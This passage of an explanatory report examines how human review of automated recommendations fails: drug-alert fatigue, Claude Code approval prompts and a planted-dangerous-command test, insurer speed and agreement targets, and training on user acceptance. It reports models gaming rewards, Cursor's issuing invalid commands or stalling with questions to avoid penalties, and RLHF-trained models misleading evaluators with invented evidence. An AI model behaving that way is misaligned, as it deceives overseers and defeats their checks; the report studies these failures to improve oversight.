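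Saving reviewers' first answers on a sample of cases could help with this, even if the reviewers later change them. If doctors are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, their first answers would disagree with the AI on 26% of recordings in the first block and 80% in the last. Most participants didn't report noticing the decline even when the researchers asked, but a manager tracking the disagreement rate would have seen it triple. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating patients one at a time.

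## Count what each reviewer sees: alert fatigue and repeated approvals

A reviewer who can check one recommendation carefully may not be able to check 300 that way. Even if accepting and refusing take the same effort, each extra prompt takes time and attention from the others. So an auditor needs to know how many recommendations, warnings and approval requests each person sees, and how many of those were worth reading.

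Much of the research comes from hospitals and clinics. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may show an alert that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. A doctor who orders the drug anyway overrides the alert, as in the prescribing trials. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to such alerts when they come often and are mostly unimportant.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

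Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). More recently, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and put the average override rate at 79.8%.

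Doctors may be right to override most alerts. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, only 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) were both correct in content and relevant to the patient. An override rate of 94% on those alerts could come from a doctor who was right every time or from one who dismissed all 105 alerts that mattered, so an override rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show whether the doctor's decisions were right.

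Researchers review patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides and found that the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. For allergy alerts, at least 63% of overrides were appropriate, but for drug-interaction alerts the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

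Two studies of drug interaction alerts differ widely on how often overrides were problematic. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often at a group of primary care practices. It found 68.2% appropriate, but some of the others put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner triggered almost half of the alerts.

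A doctor may override an alert appropriately without having thought about it. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. If nearly all alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses them unread will usually be right and will look competent in a check of past overrides. The doctor's stated reasons may not help either, since O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common ones such as "Will monitor" gave little insight into whether the doctor had alert fatigue.

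Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. If an alert leads one doctor in ten to change a dangerous order, it has done some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 13 randomised trials, eight of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Among studies without randomisation, 50 of 56 found an improvement, and that higher share is a reason to treat the more enthusiastic results with care.

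### Repeated prompts matter more than caseload

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people can't pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert as it repeats. Redesigning an alert to look new might help with desensitisation but would do little about overload.

The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the reminders are more useful for studying what makes acceptance rise or fall.

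Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning ones the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the number of visits made a detectable difference.

Taken literally, a 30% drop in the acceptance rate per extra reminder means that adding reminders can reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders the acceptance rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five it falls to 9.8%, or 0.49. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, which a comparison of different clinicians can't prove. Clinicians who get more reminders may have more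 complicated patients, though Ancker and colleagues tried to adjust for that.

Repeated alerts also tend to get the same response. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert for a patient, the chance of overriding it again for that patient was 99.9%. This is reasonable if nothing has changed, but the clinician may also dismiss the alert when something has changed.

The evidence on desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early peak followed by a decline in only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, so the season probably explains the pattern. But they also cite a study in which doctors' response to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that overrides rose over 18 months at one hospital, and rose more among doctors who received more alerts.

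The research on volume isn't unanimous either. The 2006 review found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, but it compared studies of different systems, so differences in alert quality could have hidden an effect. Ancker and colleagues' result is more useful because they compared people who used the same system. However, they measured how often clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they accepted the right ones. A smaller study they cite looked at inappropriate overrides of alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner, and found that the only associated factor was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time.

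An auditor who counts only the cases each reviewer handles could miss alert fatigue. Suppose two reviewers each handle 40 cases a day, but one sees a single prompt per case and the other sees six, four of them repeats. The first sees 40 prompts a day and the second sees 240.

### Why suppliers warn too much

Hospitals commonly buy their lists of drug interactions from specialist suppliers. According to Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, those lists are so long because suppliers' lawyers warn them that if they leave out an interaction and a patient comes to harm, the omission could become the focus of a lawsuit. An unnecessary alert barely burdens the supplier, because the doctor has to read it.

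Some suppliers' contracts also forbid hospitals to change the severity levels of alerts. This protects the supplier against a claim that its list of alerts was incomplete, but prevents the hospital from removing alerts its doctors never need. The software also records every alert a doctor ignores, and a patient's lawyer could later use that record against the doctor. Ridgely and Greenberg, writing about the United States in 2012, noted that there was practically no case law on the question. Suppliers were responding more to the fear of being sued than to lawsuits they had lost.

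A supplier writing one drug-interaction rule for every hospital also can't know a particular patient's heart rhythm or kidney function. Unless the hospital's software adds that information, the rule has to cover everyone who takes both drugs. Yet *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that when an expert panel considered which interactions deserve an alert, the most important criterion by far was the combination of the drug's and the patient's characteristics.

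Unlike a vendor paid for each accepted recommendation, the supplier of an alert doesn't need the doctor to follow it, because displaying it is enough to provide the legal protection. An AI vendor can have the same incentive if its contract makes users responsible for whatever they approve. Each extra request for approval then moves some responsibility from the vendor to the user, even if the user is too busy to read it.

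### What happens when there are fewer alerts

In 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried to reduce alert fatigue by turning off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of alerts accepted rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%.

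Even that small rise may not reflect closer attention, because the remaining interaction alerts were more serious and doctors might have accepted more of them anyway. The alerts the hospital hadn't changed are a better test of attention. Among orders with a single alert, doctors accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

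The hospital may not have removed enough alerts. Warnings about duplicates made up 77% of the single alerts that remained, and they appeared even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder more than once a day. Every type of alert also used the same font and colour, so serious ones didn't stand out. Still, the result counts against the idea that cutting the number of prompts restores attention to the rest. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a similar result from another setting, where removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month made no significant difference to prescribing. The change doesn't seem to have harmed prescribing, and it spared the doctors a lot of clicking.

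Another approach is tiering, which presents alerts differently according to their severity. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) studied its effect on hospital prescribers in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that prescribers in that study accepted 100% of the most severe alerts with tiers and 34% without. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may not have allowed overrides. If so, the figure shows that a hard stop blocks overrides, not that doctors paid more attention. Such a hard stop would also carry the risk of harmful delays seen in the warfarin trial.

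### Why people dismiss alerts but accept recommendations

Doctors override about four in five drug-interaction alerts, yet reviewers of AI recommendations often accept too many. One explanation for both is that people facing many prompts give whichever response gets them back to work with the least effort, and the screen's design determines which response that is.

At Johns Hopkins Bayview, a doctor who clicked "Override" could carry on with the order, while one who accepted the alert had to click "Erase Order" and then work out what to prescribe instead. In a queue of AI recommendations, by contrast, accepting usually completes the task and refusing creates more work. As in the effort model, reviewers give the easiest answer to prompts that are rarely worth the effort of checking. More prompts would then lead to more overrides in a hospital and more approvals in a queue.

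This is an interpretation that no study here tests directly, and two other explanations also fit. People may be answering from experience, dismissing alerts because most were irrelevant and accepting recommendations because most were right. Or they may be carrying on with what they had already decided to do, since the doctor had chosen the drug before the alert appeared, and someone who asks an AI system to do a job already wants it done.

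A deployer could tell these explanations apart by showing similar reviewers the same prompts and randomly varying which answer takes less effort. If reviewers gave the same answers either way, the effort explanation would be wrong. It would also be doubtful if the easier answer influenced reviewers facing 100 prompts no more than those facing five.

Some existing evidence limits the theory. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts in the same system, so design can't be the only influence on acceptance. Their results would also contradict the theory if "load" meant the number of patients, so the theory can hold only if what matters is the number and quality of the prompts.

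### Rare errors are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for something in an image miss it more often when it is rarely there. One likely reason for this "prevalence effect" is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Reviewers of a good AI system are in a similar position, since nearly everything they look at is fine, although reading a loan file isn't the same as searching an image.

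The prevalence effect can cancel the benefit of a better system. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, ten get through. Suppose the vendor then cuts the number of errors to ten, and reviewers, who now rarely see one, stop noticing them, so ten still get through. The system makes a fifth as many errors, but the people it affects are no safer, and the deployer is still paying for a review that now catches nothing.

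### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The best recent data on repeated approvals come from Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. It writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it prompts the user to approve or refuse actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue".

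The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, 13 times the rate for individual commands. Plans come up less often, and they're easier to judge than isolated commands because they show where the work is heading. But the gap doesn't measure vigilance alone, because users may reject a plan when they want something slightly different, whereas most commands are routine and harmless and should be approved.

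Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people would stop a dangerous command. The testers worked on a coding project in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

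Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second reviewer is most valuable when they notice mistakes that the first one misses. These testers caught only 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If they had reviewed every command after the check, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

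The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared, and people who approve everything unread may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group could have been less careful from the start.

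Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue isn't the main problem in these figures. Keeping every session short, with no other change, would raise the catch rate to perhaps 17%.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Given the sample size, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The test setting is a bigger source of doubt, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer working on their employer's live database has more reason to read prompts carefully, but also has more of them to get through in a day.

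Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is a catch rate for the group and can't show whether a few people were consistently careful or everyone was occasionally lucky. It also doesn't measure false overrides, and the automated check's 89% catch rate means little without the share of harmless commands it blocks. In Anthropic's earlier post, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, low enough to make the comparison meaningful. But in the same post it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, compared with 11% of the planted commands in the later experiment.

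Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the assistant and gains if customers conclude that approving each step is pointless. Fewer interruptions let the assistant do more work, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes. It published the experiment in the announcement that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for several subscription plans. In October it said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

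But the experiment also reflects badly on Anthropic's own product, because the prompts that failed were the safeguard it had been offering. The comparison is limited too, because Anthropic tested its automated check against people using the prompts it had designed, not against people using a better screen with fewer decisions.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

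The experiment undermines the claim that clicking "approve" several hundred times gives a person control of a system. Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the earlier post describes the automated check as no substitute for careful human review in such cases.

### Fewer, weightier decisions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that designers should treat expert attention as scarce and use it deliberately. They suggest setting limits within which an AI system can act without approval, automating checks that don't need human judgment, and presenting each finished unit of work for review as a whole. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Their position paper argues for these measures but does not test them together.

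A good batch of related actions shows the reviewer their combined effect, which may be easier to judge than each step alone. This differs from the bulk acceptance RealPage offered, which just let users accept many recommendations with one click. Batches also have to stop before any irreversible action, such as deleting files, so that the reviewer can still prevent it.

Whether it's better to show reviewers fewer decisions depends on which ones they see. Let s be the share of all errors that fall among the selected cases, and let c₁ be the catch rate for those cases. If c₀ is the catch rate when reviewers see everything, selection catches more errors when:

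s × c₁ > c₀

Suppose a reviewer has about 2 hours and 45 minutes to check 1,000 recommendations, or ten seconds each, and catches 13.6% of the 50 that are wrong, which is about seven errors. If a filter picks out 100 recommendations, including 30 of the wrong ones, the reviewer can spend 100 seconds on each in the same total time. If they catch half of those 30 errors, they stop 15, about twice as many. Errors also make up 30% of the cases they read, up from 5%, which should help keep them alert.

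But 35 errors still take effect, and no person saw 20 of them. Whoever sets the filter decides which errors nobody will see, so the deployer shouldn't leave that to a vendor that earns more when its recommendations go through. At a minimum, the deployer should approve the rule for selecting cases and have someone carefully read a random sample of the cases it leaves out. It could also plant errors to measure whether the reviewers' catch rate improves.

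Someone also has to count prompts across every system a reviewer uses. In the New York clinics, the typical clinician saw about three reminders and a little under one drug alert per visit. Each could seem reasonable to whoever added it, but the clinician had to handle them all in one appointment. A vendor can count only its own product's prompts, but the deployer can count the total for each person, shift and case, the share that were repeats, and the share that led anyone to change a decision.

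## Check what is scored: staff targets and model training

Even with a short queue and an easy way to refuse, reviewers may accept recommendations too readily if their employer scores them on speed or on agreement with the software. Some developers also train models on records of which suggestions people accepted, so careless acceptances can shape later recommendations. The review screen usually shows neither the staff targets nor how acceptances are used in training, so an auditor has to ask about both.

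### naviHealth's 1% target

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* reprints the passage. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, STAT adds that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or face termination. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide.

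Ross and Herman report in STAT that a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of a 16.6-day stay when asserting that a patient named Walter had recovered enough to lose her coverage. Her insurer issued the denial two days later. The estimate may have been a good guide to how long similar patients stay, but deciding whether Walter had recovered required looking at her own condition.

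The target applied to stays overall, but for one employee's patients it would be almost as strict as requiring every stay to match its prediction. Suppose the predictions average 16.6 days and are right on average, but individual patients' needs vary around them with a standard deviation of six days. An employee who decided 20 patients' cases on medical grounds would land within 1% of the projected total only about one time in ten. Across 1,300 patients, the differences would mostly cancel out, and the total would be within 1% about two times in three. An employee could therefore meet the target reliably only by making stays fit the predictions, though a company could reasonably use such a figure to check its predictions across thousands of patients.

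On paper, the target discourages stays that are too short as much as those that are too long. But a Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed monthly payment for each member, so it saves money only when stays are shorter. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes the health department's inspector general on the "potential incentive" this creates to deny care. It also describes Sullivan, a patient whose medical team thought she wasn't ready to go home when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. She had 18 more days of treatment and received a bill for $10,406.36. If a target counts only the days the insurer covers, a case like hers can look like a success.

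Such a target also makes the records unreliable as evidence of the algorithm's accuracy. If staff make stays match the predictions, the predictions will look accurate. A vendor that retrained its model on those records would be training it on what staff did to meet the target. Whether or not naviHealth ever did this, an auditor shouldn't accept a close match between predictions and outcomes as proof of accuracy when staff had orders to produce it.

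### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The estate of Gene Lokken, a patient, is the lead plaintiff in a class action filed against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported that month that the lawsuit could involve thousands of people in 21 states. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), the case has since survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. The internal records could help settle whether employees followed the algorithm against their own judgment, but neither development establishes that they did.

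Potter was responding to social media posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". In the complaint, that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint says very few patients appealed, so nobody has tested most of the denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna used a system called PxDx to check claims for payment. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the system let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a month.

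At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 denials take 20 hours. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for a 170-hour working month, each claim would have received only ten seconds. Giving each claim three minutes would have required about 18 doctors. An auditor can calculate this from staffing records and decision counts, without seeing the software.

The average doesn't show how the doctors divided their time. Spending two minutes on one claim in 100 and none on the rest would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. That might be sensible if someone had chosen the 1% well, but no one would have reviewed the other 99%.

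Cigna members sued in federal court in California, arguing that the company had failed to give their claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable". It said it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, as The Hospitalist reports.

If that is all PxDx does, reading the file might seldom change the result. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and the process is close to auto-accept. Cigna would need to defend it with evidence of how often the software is wrong, because it couldn't rely on the doctors to catch the errors.

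### How speed quotas change a review

Cigna also timed decisions that did involve opening a file. In early 2022 its dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there, recalled medical directors messaging her that four minutes was too short to decide a case properly. Four minutes per case is 15 cases an hour, the same pace an EviCore supervisor reportedly demanded.

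A four-minute average harms difficult cases most. If one case takes 14 minutes, the reviewer has to finish five others in two minutes each to get back to the average. A reviewer who suspects an error therefore has a reason to stop looking, because confirming it would leave less time for other cases. Refusing a recommendation also usually takes longer than accepting it, so the quota adds to whatever friction the screen already creates.

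Managers do need some way to notice a reviewer who is simply slow. They could time a sample of careful checks to find out how long the work takes, and leave refusals out of the average. They could also report how many decisions took less time than anyone would need to read the file, since an average of four minutes can hide many of these.

### How a dashboard of overrides changes it

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The first rejects 40 of the wrong recommendations and 60 correct ones, an override rate of 10%. The second rejects ten at random, an override rate of 1%. The first reviewer is more useful but looks more difficult on a dashboard that shows only override rates.

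A dashboard can push overrides down even if the manager never sets a target. If five reviewers have override rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, their average is 6%. If the two above average feel exposed and lower their rates to 6%, the average falls to 4.8%. Three reviewers are now above average, and if they lower their rates to match it, the average falls to about 4.1%, even though the software makes as many mistakes as before.

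naviHealth's reported target went further, because it turned agreement with the software into the goal. Like RealPage's use of revenue growth to judge its own software, it favoured one side before a dispute began. Requiring a minimum number of overrides wouldn't solve the problem, since a reviewer could meet the quota by refusing recommendations at random.

The same figures are more useful when managers group them by type of recommendation instead of by person. If overrides for one kind of scan triple in a month, the software may have developed a fault. Comparing individuals makes sense only when the manager also knows which overrides were right.

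### Who gets the blame

A reviewer also has to consider what happens to them if a decision turns out badly. The effort model's threshold, K ÷ (K + L), also applies here if K is the blame for refusing a right recommendation and L is the blame for accepting a wrong one. If K is nine times L, a reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble will refuse only when at least 90% sure that the recommendation is wrong. The deployer in the earlier example would want the reviewer to refuse when the chance of its being wrong is only about 9%.

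In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail judges, the economist Alex Albright found evidence that blame matters. An algorithm gave the judges a lenient recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright suggests that judges who followed the recommendation could cite it in their defense if a defendant they released was arrested for a violent crime.

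The study recorded decisions but not motives, so the judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought it was good advice. Some protection from criticism might improve the decisions of a judge who keeps people in jail mainly to avoid it. But the protection comes from following the recommendation, so a judge who departs from it is more exposed to criticism than before.

Reviewers can also become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

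Albright's and Elish's accounts are compatible if different people assign the blame. A manager may forgive an employee who followed the software, while a patient or a court may blame the same employee because their name is on the decision. The naviHealth reports describe staff exposed to both kinds of blame. Employees said they could lose their jobs for departing from the algorithm's prediction, but the company described the algorithm as a guide, which made them responsible for each decision.

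Blaming reviewers more for accepting wrong recommendations might make them check harder, but only if they have the time and evidence to do so. Otherwise they can protect themselves only by refusing more recommendations, good and bad alike, or by writing longer notes. A deployer that wants better decisions should judge both refusals and acceptances on what the reviewer could have known at the time.

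Paying reviewers for the errors they catch gets more expensive per catch as the software improves. In the effort model, suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 60% of errors, and refusing a recommendation takes no extra effort. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers spend an average of 100 minutes checking for each error they catch, so the reward for a catch has to be worth that much effort to them. When 1% are wrong, it has to be worth more than eight hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research with a similar conclusion, in which the pay needed for consistent oversight rises so sharply that an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable system to keep its reviewers engaged.

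### Training a model on acceptance

Many developers adjust a model with reinforcement learning, which gives each output a numerical reward and makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that score well. If the reward comes from users' responses, the people reviewing the model's suggestions are also training it.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on paying customers' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. Cursor first used the method on Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

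To see what such a reward teaches, suppose a model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is a, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

This is positive only when a is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when the user is less likely than that to accept. The reward values reflect how much annoyance the developer will tolerate. With −0.75 for a rejection, the threshold would be 50%. This design is sensible for a code editor, because users complain most about frequent unwanted suggestions.

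The reward doesn't measure whether the suggestion was right. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, so that it earns an average reward of 0.15. If one in ten of the accepted suggestions contains a bug and should have scored −10, the true average is −0.28, but the model would still learn to show more suggestions of this kind.

How much the reward favours accuracy depends on the reviewers. Let q again be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. The chance of acceptance is then:

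a = 1 − f − q(c − f)

Reducing errors raises acceptance only in proportion to c − f, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject minus the share of right ones they reject. If the two rates are equal, reducing errors doesn't raise acceptance at all. At the rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 39% and 28%, cutting the errors in 1,000 recommendations from 50 to 25 would produce only about three more acceptances. Wording the right recommendations more persuasively, so that the false-override rate fell by one percentage point, would produce nine or ten more. If a reviewer caught 80% of errors and refused nothing else, removing the same 25 errors would produce 20 more acceptances.

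Training a model on whether reviewers accept its recommendations works worst when the reviewers are weak, which is when a deployer most needs the software to be right. A vendor that tests different wordings and keeps whichever gets more acceptances is responding to the same incentive, even if it never retrains the model. If its contract pays per acceptance, the extra acceptances also bring it more money.

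### What counts as a rejection

Someone also has to decide how to score a user who does nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with an open-source code editor in which pressing Tab counts as acceptance. Doing anything else, or waiting more than ten seconds, counts as rejection. A programmer who reads a suggestion for 12 seconds before accepting it would therefore count as rejecting it. For longer work, a rule like this would favour recommendations that people can approve at a glance.

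Training can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the scoring. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

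Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated test, because people trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. That condition is hard to meet because users object only to mistakes they notice, such as a broken command. If a suggestion contains a security flaw, someone other than the programmer who accepted it may have to deal with the flaw later.

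Cursor's own metrics partly address this problem. When it compared versions of its model, it tracked how often edits stayed in the codebase, which rose by 2.28%, and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, which fell by 3.13%. Code that stays in the codebase has usually had to work, so an edit's survival is better evidence than its initial acceptance.

### An experiment in training for approval

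*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether such training misleads people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In practice, the ratings usually come from a second model trained to imitate human ratings.

The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two versions of the stand-in, one built for the task and one based on general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on simple tests. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

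Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after, evaluators caught far fewer errors:

| Task | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passages, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's false arguments were more consistent, with invented or selective evidence. Its programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the evaluators wrote.

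Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages short. In 86% to 88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The stand-in for the human raters was given none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good, whether or not the answer was correct.

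The critics fixed the version with the general reward, gave both models the whole passage, and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near the 50% expected from guessing. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or fix the other two versions, so they haven't shown that the evaluators would have done better. Still, the original figures can't be taken as the normal effect of RLHF. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behavior has occurred in products trained on user feedback.

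Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was intentional, because human judges often work under similar limits. That defence is weak for an ordinary training run but more relevant to a review of recommendations, because some reviewers do work that way. A doctor who denies a claim without opening the file has as little evidence as the stand-in that never saw the passage. If a vendor trained a model on such denials, the model would learn almost nothing from the doctor's sign-off about whether the claim deserved payment.

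### Written rationales

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact projects, suggests that attaching a fluent explanation to an AI recommendation can weaken human review. Language models can now write one for every recommendation, and many buyers regard this as a safeguard. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage projects. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

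Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations, with or without rationales, were 19% more likely to side with them than those who worked alone. That figure covers both AI groups, though people often attribute it to the rationales. The rationales raised agreement further, especially with recommendations to reject a project, without improving the quality of decisions. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on rationales, but not against using the AI, since both AI groups did better than the people working alone.

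*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the study, whose findings are more negative. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales didn't. The rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects bad advice, so evaluators rejected more good projects. A project counted as good if an expert panel would have advanced it. The panel could be wrong too, particularly about unusual ideas, and nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

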